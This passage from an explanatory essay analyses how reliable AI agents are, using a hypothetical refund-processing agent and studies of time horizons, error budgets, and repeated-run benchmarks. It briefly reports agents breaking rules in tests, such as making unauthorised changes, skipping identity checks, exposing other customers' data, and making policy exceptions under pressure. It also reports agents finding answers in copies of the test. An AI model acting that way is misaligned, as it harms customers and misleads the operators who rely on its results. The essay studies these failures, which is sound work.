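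The human times are themselves a source of error. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons assuming that METR's human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

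The trend in these horizons is therefore more certain than their current length. METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days and expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace. Ord explains why they might in his earlier essay. If the hazard rate falls by the same factor at every point in a task, every horizon lengthens by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. With a doubling time of 131 days, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant, and about 3.7 years after if k is 0.6.

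In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A six-minute refund would lie in the middle of this flat stretch, which none of the curves in the table has.

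Agents may also have much shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with an estimate derived from METR's data and a broad index of benchmark scores. The estimate put the 80% horizon of the most capable models in September at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, so much of the larger gap comes from comparing different models. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This objection is serious because, if more than a fifth of tasks at every length are impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% success at any length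 and so has no 80% horizon.

### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a run went on, which means the hazard rate rose, while Hamilton found a falling hazard rate. Both can be right, because they measured different things. Sinha and colleagues followed single runs from turn to turn. Hamilton compared short tasks with long ones in METR's data, which show only whether an agent completed each task and how long that task takes a person. Those tasks differ in more than length.

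The average hazard rate, or chance of failing at the next step, can fall across a set of tasks even while it rises within each one, because hard tasks tend to fail early. For example, an agent might start 50 easy tasks, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and 50 hard ones, with a 20% chance. The average chance of failure on the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, about 45 of the easy tasks are still running but only about 5 of the hard ones. If the agent's error rates then rise by half, to 1.5% and 30%, its average chance of failure on the eleventh step is only 4.5%, because nearly all the remaining tasks are easy.

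Ord raised this possibility in the 2025 essay. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens. The same could be true of the human curve, since it pools people of different ability. A k below 1 therefore doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

METR has evidence that its tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR then gave for GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only one task in 64 and failed in all six on another one in 64, leaving 97% with mixed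 results. So much more of the uncertainty was about which task GPT-5 had been given than about how a particular run would go.

Luck in the individual run seems to have played a larger part for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than GPT-5, though the comparison is rough because there were so few tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten only some of the time, and the other five never.

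In Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model, each task has its own difficulty, which combines an estimate based on how long the task takes a human, an adjustment for its family of similar tasks, and a remainder specific to that task. The model also allows an AI's repeated runs of a task to resemble each other more than the task's difficulty alone would explain, because an AI may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. This approach predicted results on held-out tasks better than one based only on human time.

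Suppose that 40 of the refund shop's 50 daily failures come from requests that the agent always gets wrong, such as orders paid for partly with a gift card, and the other 10 come from occasional slips. The agent then slips on about one step in 6,000, not the one in 1,200 that the 1% failure rate would imply if every failure were a slip. If the shop doubled the number of steps in each request, failures would rise to about 60 a day, whereas pⁿ would predict almost 100. Cutting the process from 12 steps to six would prevent only about five failures a day, while fixing the requests that the agent always gets wrong would prevent 40.

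### What recovery does to the curve

A wrong step ruins the task only if nobody corrects it in time. The refund agent might choose the wrong blender order at step 4, then read a delivery record at step 5 that is dated last spring, although the customer says the jar arrived yesterday. An agent that notices the mismatch can go back and find the right order.

Take an agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps and never recovers. After 12 steps it has an 89% chance of being on the right track, after 100 steps 37%, and after 693 steps 0.1%. Now suppose that whenever it is off track, it has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. Its chance of being on track after 12 steps is 96%. After 100 steps it is 95%, and after 693 steps it is still 95%. With c for the chance of repair and q for the chance of a mistake, the curve levels off at

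c / (q + c),

which here is 0.20 / 0.21. Mistakes keep happening at the same rate, but the agent repairs old ones as it makes new ones. The remaining 5% or so are runs that end with a mistake still unrepaired, often a recent one.

Few real tasks allow unlimited repair. If one mistake in ten is permanent, the same agent's chance of success after 100 steps is 87% instead of 95%, and it keeps falling by about 0.1% a step. The loss on the first step is 1%, so the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, just as it does when easy and hard tasks are mixed.

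This makes Hamilton's explanation of the human figures hard to test. Hamilton suggests that people have a lower k because they are better at correcting their errors, and that developers should train agents to do the same, since larger models showed no sign of learning this on their own. That may well be right, but a mixture of tasks or of people would produce the same curve, and data on success and task length cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can find out how much of the pattern comes from the tasks by repeating the same task many times, as METR did with GPT-5. They can also plant a mistake partway through a run, as Sinha and colleagues did, to see what an agent does next.

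The shop could run the second kind of test on copies of old requests. It would give the agent the wrong blender at step 4 and count how often the agent switches back to the right one before step 10. After step 10 the money has gone, so switching blenders is no longer enough to fix the mistake.

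## How reliable does an agent have to be?

The refund shop can work out how reliable its agent must be from the value of a correct refund and the cost of a wrong one. The required reliability changes a lot if even a few failures are very expensive.

### The break-even failure rate

Let v be the value of a correct task, c the average cost of a failure, k the cost of checking per task and p the task failure rate. The agent is worth running if

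(1 − p) × v > p × c + k,

which means that the highest failure rate the shop can afford is

p = (v − k) / (v + c).

Suppose each correct refund saves the shop $3 in clerks' time, after model costs. Each wrong one costs an average of $40 in lost money, repair work and customers who don't come back. The shop also checks 100 refunds a day at $1 each, which adds 2 cents to the cost of each of the day's 5,000 refunds. At a 1% failure rate, the agent saves an average of $2.97 per refund, while failures cost 40 cents and checking costs 2 cents. That leaves $2.55 per refund, or $12,750 a day. The agent would break even at a failure rate of 6.9%, or almost 350 failures a day.

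An agent that breaks even may still be worth improving if the improvement costs less than it saves. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide to running large software services, gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% would be worth at most $900, because another 0.09% of requests would succeed. That figure counts only lost sales. Each time the refund agent gets a refund right instead of wrong, the shop gains $3 and also avoids a $40 loss, so going from 99% to 99.9% would be worth $1,935 a day, or about $706,000 a year.

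The next step, to 99.99%, would be worth only about $71,000 a year, because only a tenth as many failures are left to prevent. Each step also tends to cost more than the last, and Google warns that one improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before. If each step cost $200,000 a year, the shop should pay for only the first.

On the same figures, having a person check every refund would cost more than it saves. At $1 per check, it would cost $5,000 a day, while preventing all 50 failures would save only $2,150.

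### When one failure in a hundred leaks personal data

Now suppose that one in a hundred of the agent's failures sends a customer's address and order history to a stranger. The failure rate is still 1%, but the agent leaks data every two days. If each leak costs the shop $50,000 in legal work, compensation and lost customers, the average failure costs about $540 instead of $40. The agent now loses the shop more than $12,000 a day.

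To break even by reducing failures of every kind equally, the shop would have to cut its failure rate to 0.55%, preventing more than 22 failures a day. It could also break even by halving only the leaks, which means preventing one failure every four days.

The $50,000 cost of a leak is a guess, but the shop doesn't need an exact figure. With one leak every two days, the agent breaks even if each leak costs the shop about $25,500, so the shop only has to judge whether its true cost is above or below that. Much of the harm falls on the customer, though, so a shop that counts only its own losses will tolerate too many leaks.

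An agent's overall failure rate can fall while its failures do more damage. Suppose an update cuts the agent's ordinary failures from 49.5 a day to 40 but doubles the leaks to one a day. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.82%, while the daily cost of failures rises from about $27,000 to $51,600.

### A separate limit for each kind of failure

The shop can avoid this problem by sorting failures into classes by severity and setting a maximum failure rate for each class. Suppose it accepts an average failure cost of 40 cents per refund and allots 10 cents to each of four classes. The maximum rate for each class is then 10 cents divided by the cost of one failure in that class.

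| Kind of failure | Cost of each | Highest acceptable rate | At 5,000 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, wrong details in the message | $10 | 1 in 100 | 50 a day |
| Wrong amount or wrong decision | $40 | 1 in 400 | 12 or 13 a day |
| Large payment to the wrong person | $2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | one every 4 days |
| Personal data sent to a stranger | $50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | one every 100 days |

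Together these limits allow about 1.26% of refunds to go wrong. The leaking agent fails on 1%, so it would pass a test of the overall rate. But it leaks data on one refund in 10,000, 50 times the limit for leaks.

Google makes a similar distinction for an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they may be right to shut the app down until they find the cause. Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend treating any decline in their safety metrics as a breach of a hard limit, which good scores on other metrics cannot offset.

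### Targets in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators also set stricter limits for more severe failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, gives these limits as average probabilities per flight hour. The limit is about one in 1,000 for minor failures, such as those that cause physical discomfort, and one in 100,000 for major ones, which may injure people. It is one in 10 million for hazardous failures, which may kill a few people, and one in a billion for catastrophic ones, which cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft.

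The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share of that rate, one per billion hours. The figure is therefore a limit for each type of catastrophic failure, but Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which makes it sound like a limit for the whole aircraft.

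Besides a low calculated probability of catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause one. A similar rule for the refund agent would be that no single wrong step can leak data.

The FAA also limits how long certain faults can stay hidden. One accepted method is to multiply the failure rate by the time a fault can go unnoticed and keep the result at or below 1/1,000. Suppose the shop has a filter that blocks messages containing another customer's address, and it silently stops working about once in 1,000 days. By this rule, the shop would have to test the filter every day.

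IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a machine, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. As Omron, a maker of automation equipment, points out, the standard does not specify which level a given application needs. Engineers have to work that out from the risk. PR electronics, which makes industrial electronics, lists the limits in two different units:

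| Level | Systems rarely called on: chance of failure per demand | Systems in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line between the two columns at one demand a year. The refund agent handles about 208 refunds an hour, so the hourly limits apply to it. With a 1% failure rate, it fails about twice an hour, some 200,000 times the limit for SIL 1. Judged per refund, the same failure rate would wrongly put it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Wrong refunds rarely endanger anyone, so the shop has no reason to aim for the SIL 1 limit, but it does need to choose carefully between measuring failures per refund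 and per hour.

A limit per task suits ordinary failures, because if volume doubles, the savings and the losses both double and the break-even rate stays the same. A limit per day or per year is better for harms that the shop will tolerate only a certain number of times in that period. If it will accept one leak every 100 days, doubling the volume halves the acceptable rate, from one leak in 500,000 refunds to one in a million.

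### Dividing a target among the steps

Developers work on individual steps, so they need to know how many errors each step can have. If every step has the same error rate e, a 1% limit over 12 steps means that (1 − e)¹² = 0.99, so

e = 1 − 0.99^(1/12) ≈ 0.084%,

which is the agent's present rate. Simply dividing 1% by 12 gives almost the same answer. Industrial engineers use this shortcut in reverse. Schneider Electric, in *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, explains that they add up the failure rates of all the parts in a safety function and check that the total is within the limit.

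Equal shares are rarely best, because some steps are much harder than others. Finding a customer's account may be a simple database search, while picking the right order (step 4) and applying the policy (step 7) take judgment. The shop could allow an error rate of 0.35% for each of those two steps and 0.03% for each of the other ten, which still adds up to 1%.

The limit for leaks has to be divided differently. Data can reach a stranger mainly through step 3, if the agent accepts the wrong person as the account holder, or step 12, if it puts the wrong information in the message. Splitting the limit of one in 500,000 equally between them gives each step one in a million. The average allowance of 0.084% would let step 12 go wrong about four times a day, even if every error leaked data.

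These allowances are stricter than necessary if the agent can correct its own mistakes. An agent that fixed half of its wrong steps in time could make errors twice as often.

### What happens when the budget runs out

A limit is of little use unless somebody acts when the agent exceeds it. Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running software services, uses an error budget for this. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes one for a game service. With a 99.9% target and a million requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds it, the team stops all changes except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate the cause and write up its findings.

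Stopping changes makes sense for Google because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. Even so, Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort. In another post, Google Cloud lists milder steps that come first: sending an automatic alert when the target is at risk, then asking the developers for help.

A budget also settles arguments between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and the engineers responsible for stability. Releases can go ahead as long as some of the budget is left. Google treats a target as both a minimum and a maximum, because a service that is far more reliable than necessary could have been improving faster. The refund shop could also use a surplus, for instance to let the agent handle new kinds of request. This is reasonable when the surplus is for wrong dates in messages, but an unused allowance for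 data leaks is no reason to take more risks with personal data.

A shop that wants to keep its failure rate below 1% needs an agent that usually fails much less often than that. At its normal rate of 50 failures a day, the agent uses the shop's entire budget of 1,500 a month, so one bad day would put it over. In Google Cloud's example, everyday errors use only half the budget. For the same margin, the agent would need a normal failure rate of 0.5%.

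A freeze would also help the shop less than it helps Google. The agent's ordinary failures would continue at 50 a day, and a model provider might make its own changes. The shop would also need to act in some other way, such as by sending the worst-affected kinds of request to staff.

If 60% of failures are silent and take 60 days to discover, the shop will count only 600 of the 1,500 failures in the agent's first month and conclude that it has most of its budget left. It has to estimate the other 900 from random checks.

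### Clerks make mistakes too

One objection to strict targets is that the people who would otherwise do the work also make mistakes. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. People who typed data into a database got 0.29% of fields wrong, or 0.14% when two people entered the same data independently. The error rate was 6.57% when people had to find the information in medical records.

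These error rates are per field, and a refund involves several fields. If a clerk made 12 entries for each refund, each with a 0.29% chance of error, about 3.4% of refunds would contain a mistake. Clerks also have to find the right order and interpret the policy, which is more like searching medical records, although a shop's records are usually tidier.

*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports error rates per field and per participant record at four study sites. Before correction, between 0.02% and 2.12% of fields were wrong, but between 8% and 44% of participants' records had at least one error. At the site with the highest rates, the affected records had about 33 errors each, so human mistakes can cluster too.

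Benefit payments are a closer comparison, because officials apply rules to decide how much to pay each person. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) that official mistakes and delays led to overpayments worth 0.4% of spending and underpayments worth another 0.4%. The department underpaid 2 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and 7 in 100 for Disability Living Allowance. It attributes all underpayments to official error. Benefit claims are more complicated than refunds and can run for years, so the shop's clerks would probably make fewer mistakes.

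On this evidence, an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong could easily match or beat the clerks. Counting the clerks' errors also raises the break-even failure rate, below which the agent is cheaper. If clerks got 2% of refunds wrong and each error cost $40, their errors would average 80 cents per refund, and the break-even rate would rise from 6.9% to 8.8%.

But an agent can do more damage than a person with the same error rate, because it handles more tasks in the same time. Suppose a clerk who handles 100 refunds a day misunderstands a rule that affects one refund in ten. After three days, the clerk has made 30 mistakes. An agent with the same misunderstanding would have made 1,500, which is the shop's entire error budget for the month.

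The agent's mistake may also take longer to find because the agent applies the same wrong rule to everyone. Fifty clerks would handle some similar cases differently, and those inconsistencies would give colleagues and customers a reason to ask questions.

People can also share a mistake for a long time. From 1978 to 2010, a UK scheme protected the state pensions of people who stayed at home to care for others, but officials failed to record some people's years in it. DWP still lists these omissions among the main causes of pension underpayments in 2026. But an agent's developers can correct a misunderstood rule once for all future refunds, whereas a manager would have to retrain 50 clerks.

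A fair comparison would compare the agent's and the clerks' error rates within each severity class. A clerk may make more small mistakes than the agent but would probably avoid a serious one, such as refunding $9,000 for a blender.

### Autonomy and cheap mistakes

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should meet higher standards. They suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live work. For example, suppose an agent fails on 5% of tasks and human reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so that errors get through on 1% of tasks. To remove the reviewers without letting more errors through, the company would first have to cut the agent's failure rate from 5% to 1%.

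Others may reply that many tasks don't need a high standard because they are inexpensive and easy to undo, and the break-even condition supports this too. Suppose another agent sorts incoming messages into folders, saving 10 cents when it is right and costing 20 cents when somebody has to move a message. If nobody checks its work, it breaks even at a failure rate of one in three. The FAA likewise sets no probability limit for failures that have no effect on safety.

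The two views are compatible, because autonomy matters only in combination with how bad a failure would be. An unsupervised agent that sorts messages can be much less reliable than a supervised one that suggests drug doses.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% said their organisations let certain low-risk agents or changes go live without human review, while 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

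A mistake is easy to undo only if someone notices it in time. Moving a misfiled complaint takes seconds, but if nobody opens the folder for a month, the customer waits a month for an answer. Small mistakes can also add up, as they did for the beverage maker whose system kept ordering more production. The shop should therefore base its estimate of the harm from a failure on how many times the agent is likely to repeat it before anyone notices.

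## How reliable are present agents when measured?

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails on the same 10%, like the gift-card agent described earlier, so its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is 0.90. The other has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

If an agent fails the same 10% of tasks every time, a company can identify those tasks and send them elsewhere, but running them again would achieve nothing. For an agent that has a 10% chance of failing any given task, running each task three times and taking the majority result would cut failures to 2.8%, if the runs are independent. A company needs to run each task more than once to learn which kind of agent it has before paying for either remedy.

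### Testing 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic repeatedly on the same tasks from two benchmarks. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. The researchers also used the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had no known errors.

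The protocol had these parts:

- five runs of each task under identical conditions, with the model's built-in randomness switched off where the provider allows it;
- five rewordings of each task, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments;
- faults, such as timeouts and server errors, in 20% of tool calls;
- changes of format, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

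After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

To score outcome consistency, the researchers take p̂, the share of runs of a task that succeeded, and average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. With enough runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results site, the first version of the formula gave a 0 to every task with mixed results. Four outside readers spotted the error.

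Robustness is a ratio of success rates:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that does better under changed conditions gets no extra credit.

The table gives results on the airline tasks for six of the models. The results come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and, for Google's models, from its *Provider* page.

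| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to tool faults | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
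| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

### Steady or erratic?

The airline results appear to come from three runs per task, although the paper's protocol specifies five. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs of each of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%.

With three runs per task, any task with mixed results has a consistency score of 1/9, so the number of mixed tasks can be calculated from the overall score. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks. To reach 62 successes in 78 runs, it must have succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks and failed every time on 2 or 3. Its pass^3, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs, was 69% or 73%. Its pass@3, the share it completed at least once, was 88% or 92%. An erratic agent with the same 79.5% chance of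 success on every task would have an expected pass^3 of 50%. A steady agent with the same overall accuracy, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task, would have a pass^3 of 79.5%. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 was closer to the steady agent.

GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent* page gives it an overall consistency of 0.61, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks. The overall figure covers the agent's actions and resource use as well as its outcomes. Outcome consistency alone was 0.60 on GAIA. If those results also come from three runs, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 45% of the questions. GAIA lets an agent search the web in many different ways, whereas an airline agent has a short list of tools and a policy to follow.

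The researchers also compared the actions in each run and found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order could matter for the refund agent even when most runs end well, because checking for an earlier refund is useful only before the payment. Time and computing costs also varied between runs of the same task. Based on GPT-5.5's scores, their standard deviation was about half the average on GAIA and about a sixth on the airline tasks.

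Outcome consistency counts reliable failure the same as reliable success, so a shop can't choose a model on that score alone. Claude 3 Haiku failed in 62 of its 78 airline runs, the same number that GPT-5.5 completed. Haiku still scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, because it failed all three times on 16 to 18 of the tasks.

This complicates the finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, so Google's models make a better comparison. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the smaller and faster model, was about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 0.86 for outcome consistency against Pro's 0.79. But that gap is a difference of only two tasks, since Flash had mixed results on four and Pro on six. On GAIA, the two were almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.83. The evidence suggests that using a larger model doesn't improve consistency, but it is too limited to show that smaller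 models are better.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when the researchers injected faults into their tools. Rewording the questions had a larger effect, leaving models with 66% to 100% of their normal accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 97% with faulty tools but only 69% with reworded questions, which lowered its accuracy from 46.7% to about 32%.

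Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, since a failed database call seems a more serious problem than a casually worded request. They suggest that rewording does more harm on GAIA because a slightly different reading of the question can start a different search. On the airline tasks, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid series of tool calls. Even there, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about a sixth of its accuracy when requests were reworded.

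The fault test was milder than "20% of calls" suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten survives all three retries, so the agent would see a fault on about 2% of calls. Nine in ten of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, which produce explicit errors. Only 5% were truncated data, the fault that most often led agents to assert a wrong answer in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The high scores are therefore good evidence that agents can handle occasional faults that produce explicit errors, but little evidence of how they handle faults that don't. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also combines repeated runs, altered tasks and infrastructure faults, but varies the strength of the alterations and faults.

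In the rewording test, GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some requests, and an agent that fails on such a request may not be at fault. In one published example, a customer with "3 checked bags" becomes one with three bags in total, which could change the price. That example comes from a different style of rewording than the one used for the main results.

Neither test could detect the small drops in accuracy that would matter to the refund shop. If the refund agent kept 99% of its normal accuracy when customers reworded their requests, it would score 0.99, but its failures would double from 50 a day to about 100. On the airline tasks, a single extra failure among GPT-5.5's 62 successes would lower its score by 1.6%, so a perfect 1.00 there doesn't rule out a drop large enough to double the shop's failures.

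### Does the agent know when it has failed?

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is whether the agent is more confident on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails. The researchers measure it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

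An agent can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its failures from its successes. If the refund agent stated 99% confidence on every request, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the shop could not use those statements to find the day's 50 failures.

Between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, calibration on the airline tasks rose from 0.73 to 0.89 and discrimination from 0.57 to 0.72. On GAIA, the calibration of Google's Flash models rose from 0.63 to 0.79 between versions 2.5 and 3.5, but their discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Claude 3 Haiku's discrimination of 0.41 on the airline tasks is worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident when it had failed. For most models, setting aside the least confident airline runs raised accuracy no more than setting aside runs at random, which is a serious limitation for a company that wants to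 use confidence to decide which cases people should see.

The study's overall predictability score partly hides this because it tends to rise with accuracy, even if the agent cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It is a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA, where it got 79.2% of questions right. If it had stated 79% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.835.

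### Breaking the rules

For the airline tasks, the judge checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missed identity checks, exposure of other customers' data and exceptions to policy made under pressure. It found a violation in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 runs, 4 of GPT-5.2's and 5 of GPT-5.5's. The newer models are clearly much safer than the oldest one, but the two GPT models differ by only one run.

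Rare violations can still be serious. GPT-5.5's five violations had an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1, so the judge must have rated at least one of them high. A run can also break a rule and still end correctly. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking without checking the caller's identity. The outcome is right if the caller is the account holder, but an impostor could get a booking changed the same way. A shop that checks only whether refunds are correct would miss such violations.

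GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged the work of models two years newer. The researchers acknowledge that using an AI judge introduces its own reliability problems, and they plan to have people validate the safety results.

### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because present models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect models to keep falling short, since researchers will design harder tests as models improve. Their argument answers the objection that a capable enough agent would never fail, so its reliability would not need to be measured separately.

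The airline results give each side some support. GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks and failed every time on 7 or 8. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 and failed every time on 2 or 3. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed on all three attempts, therefore rose by at least 19 percentage points, as much as accuracy did, and a customer would notice the difference. Yet GPT-5.5 still had mixed results on five tasks, compared with six for GPT-5.2.

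How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, while GPT-5.5 has 71.1% and 0.84. Because even a model as weak as Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.69 on reliability, that score has little room to rise. The gap to a perfect score shrank by about two-thirds for accuracy and about half for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The lag on GAIA is harder to attribute to the scale, because Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors.

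Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The researchers also used only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results considerably. When they audited their GAIA scaffold, they found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file or on websites that had copied the test. Agents had also failed every question with an Excel file because a software component was missing, and those failures would have looked like perfect consistency. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. Switching off randomness may also make agents look steadier than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

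### Results from the second half of 2026

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports a larger repeated-run test from July 2026. Toloka, which supplies data and evaluations for AI, compared GPT-5.5 with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The test had 711 business tasks in fields such as airlines, logistics and bank personnel work, and each model tried every task five times. A run counted as a success only if the agent left the database exactly as an expert had specified.

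| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

Both newer models did worse at both settings, although Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests. They also completed fewer tasks in all five runs, but some of those differences may be due to chance. The largest losses were on tasks that other models often complete, so the newer models did not seem to lack the ability to do them.

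Toloka examined the 153 tasks whose results had changed most. On tasks that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures involved an unnecessary action or a wrong value in a record. The newer models usually found the right information and took the right action, but then kept acting. The share of runs that repeated an identical tool call rose from 19% to between 24% and 30%. In the refund shop, an agent that repeats calls might issue the correct refund twice.

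The GPT-5.6 models also checked their work more often. They read a record back after their final change to it 7–10% of the time, compared with 3.2% for GPT-5.5. About nine in ten final changes still went unchecked, and an agent that reads a record back can miss a mistake in it.

GPT-5.6 seems to be an exception, since the other 11 upgrades Toloka examined all improved results on these tasks. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so it can't rule out a hidden change in how OpenAI ran the models. A customer would see the same extra failures either way.

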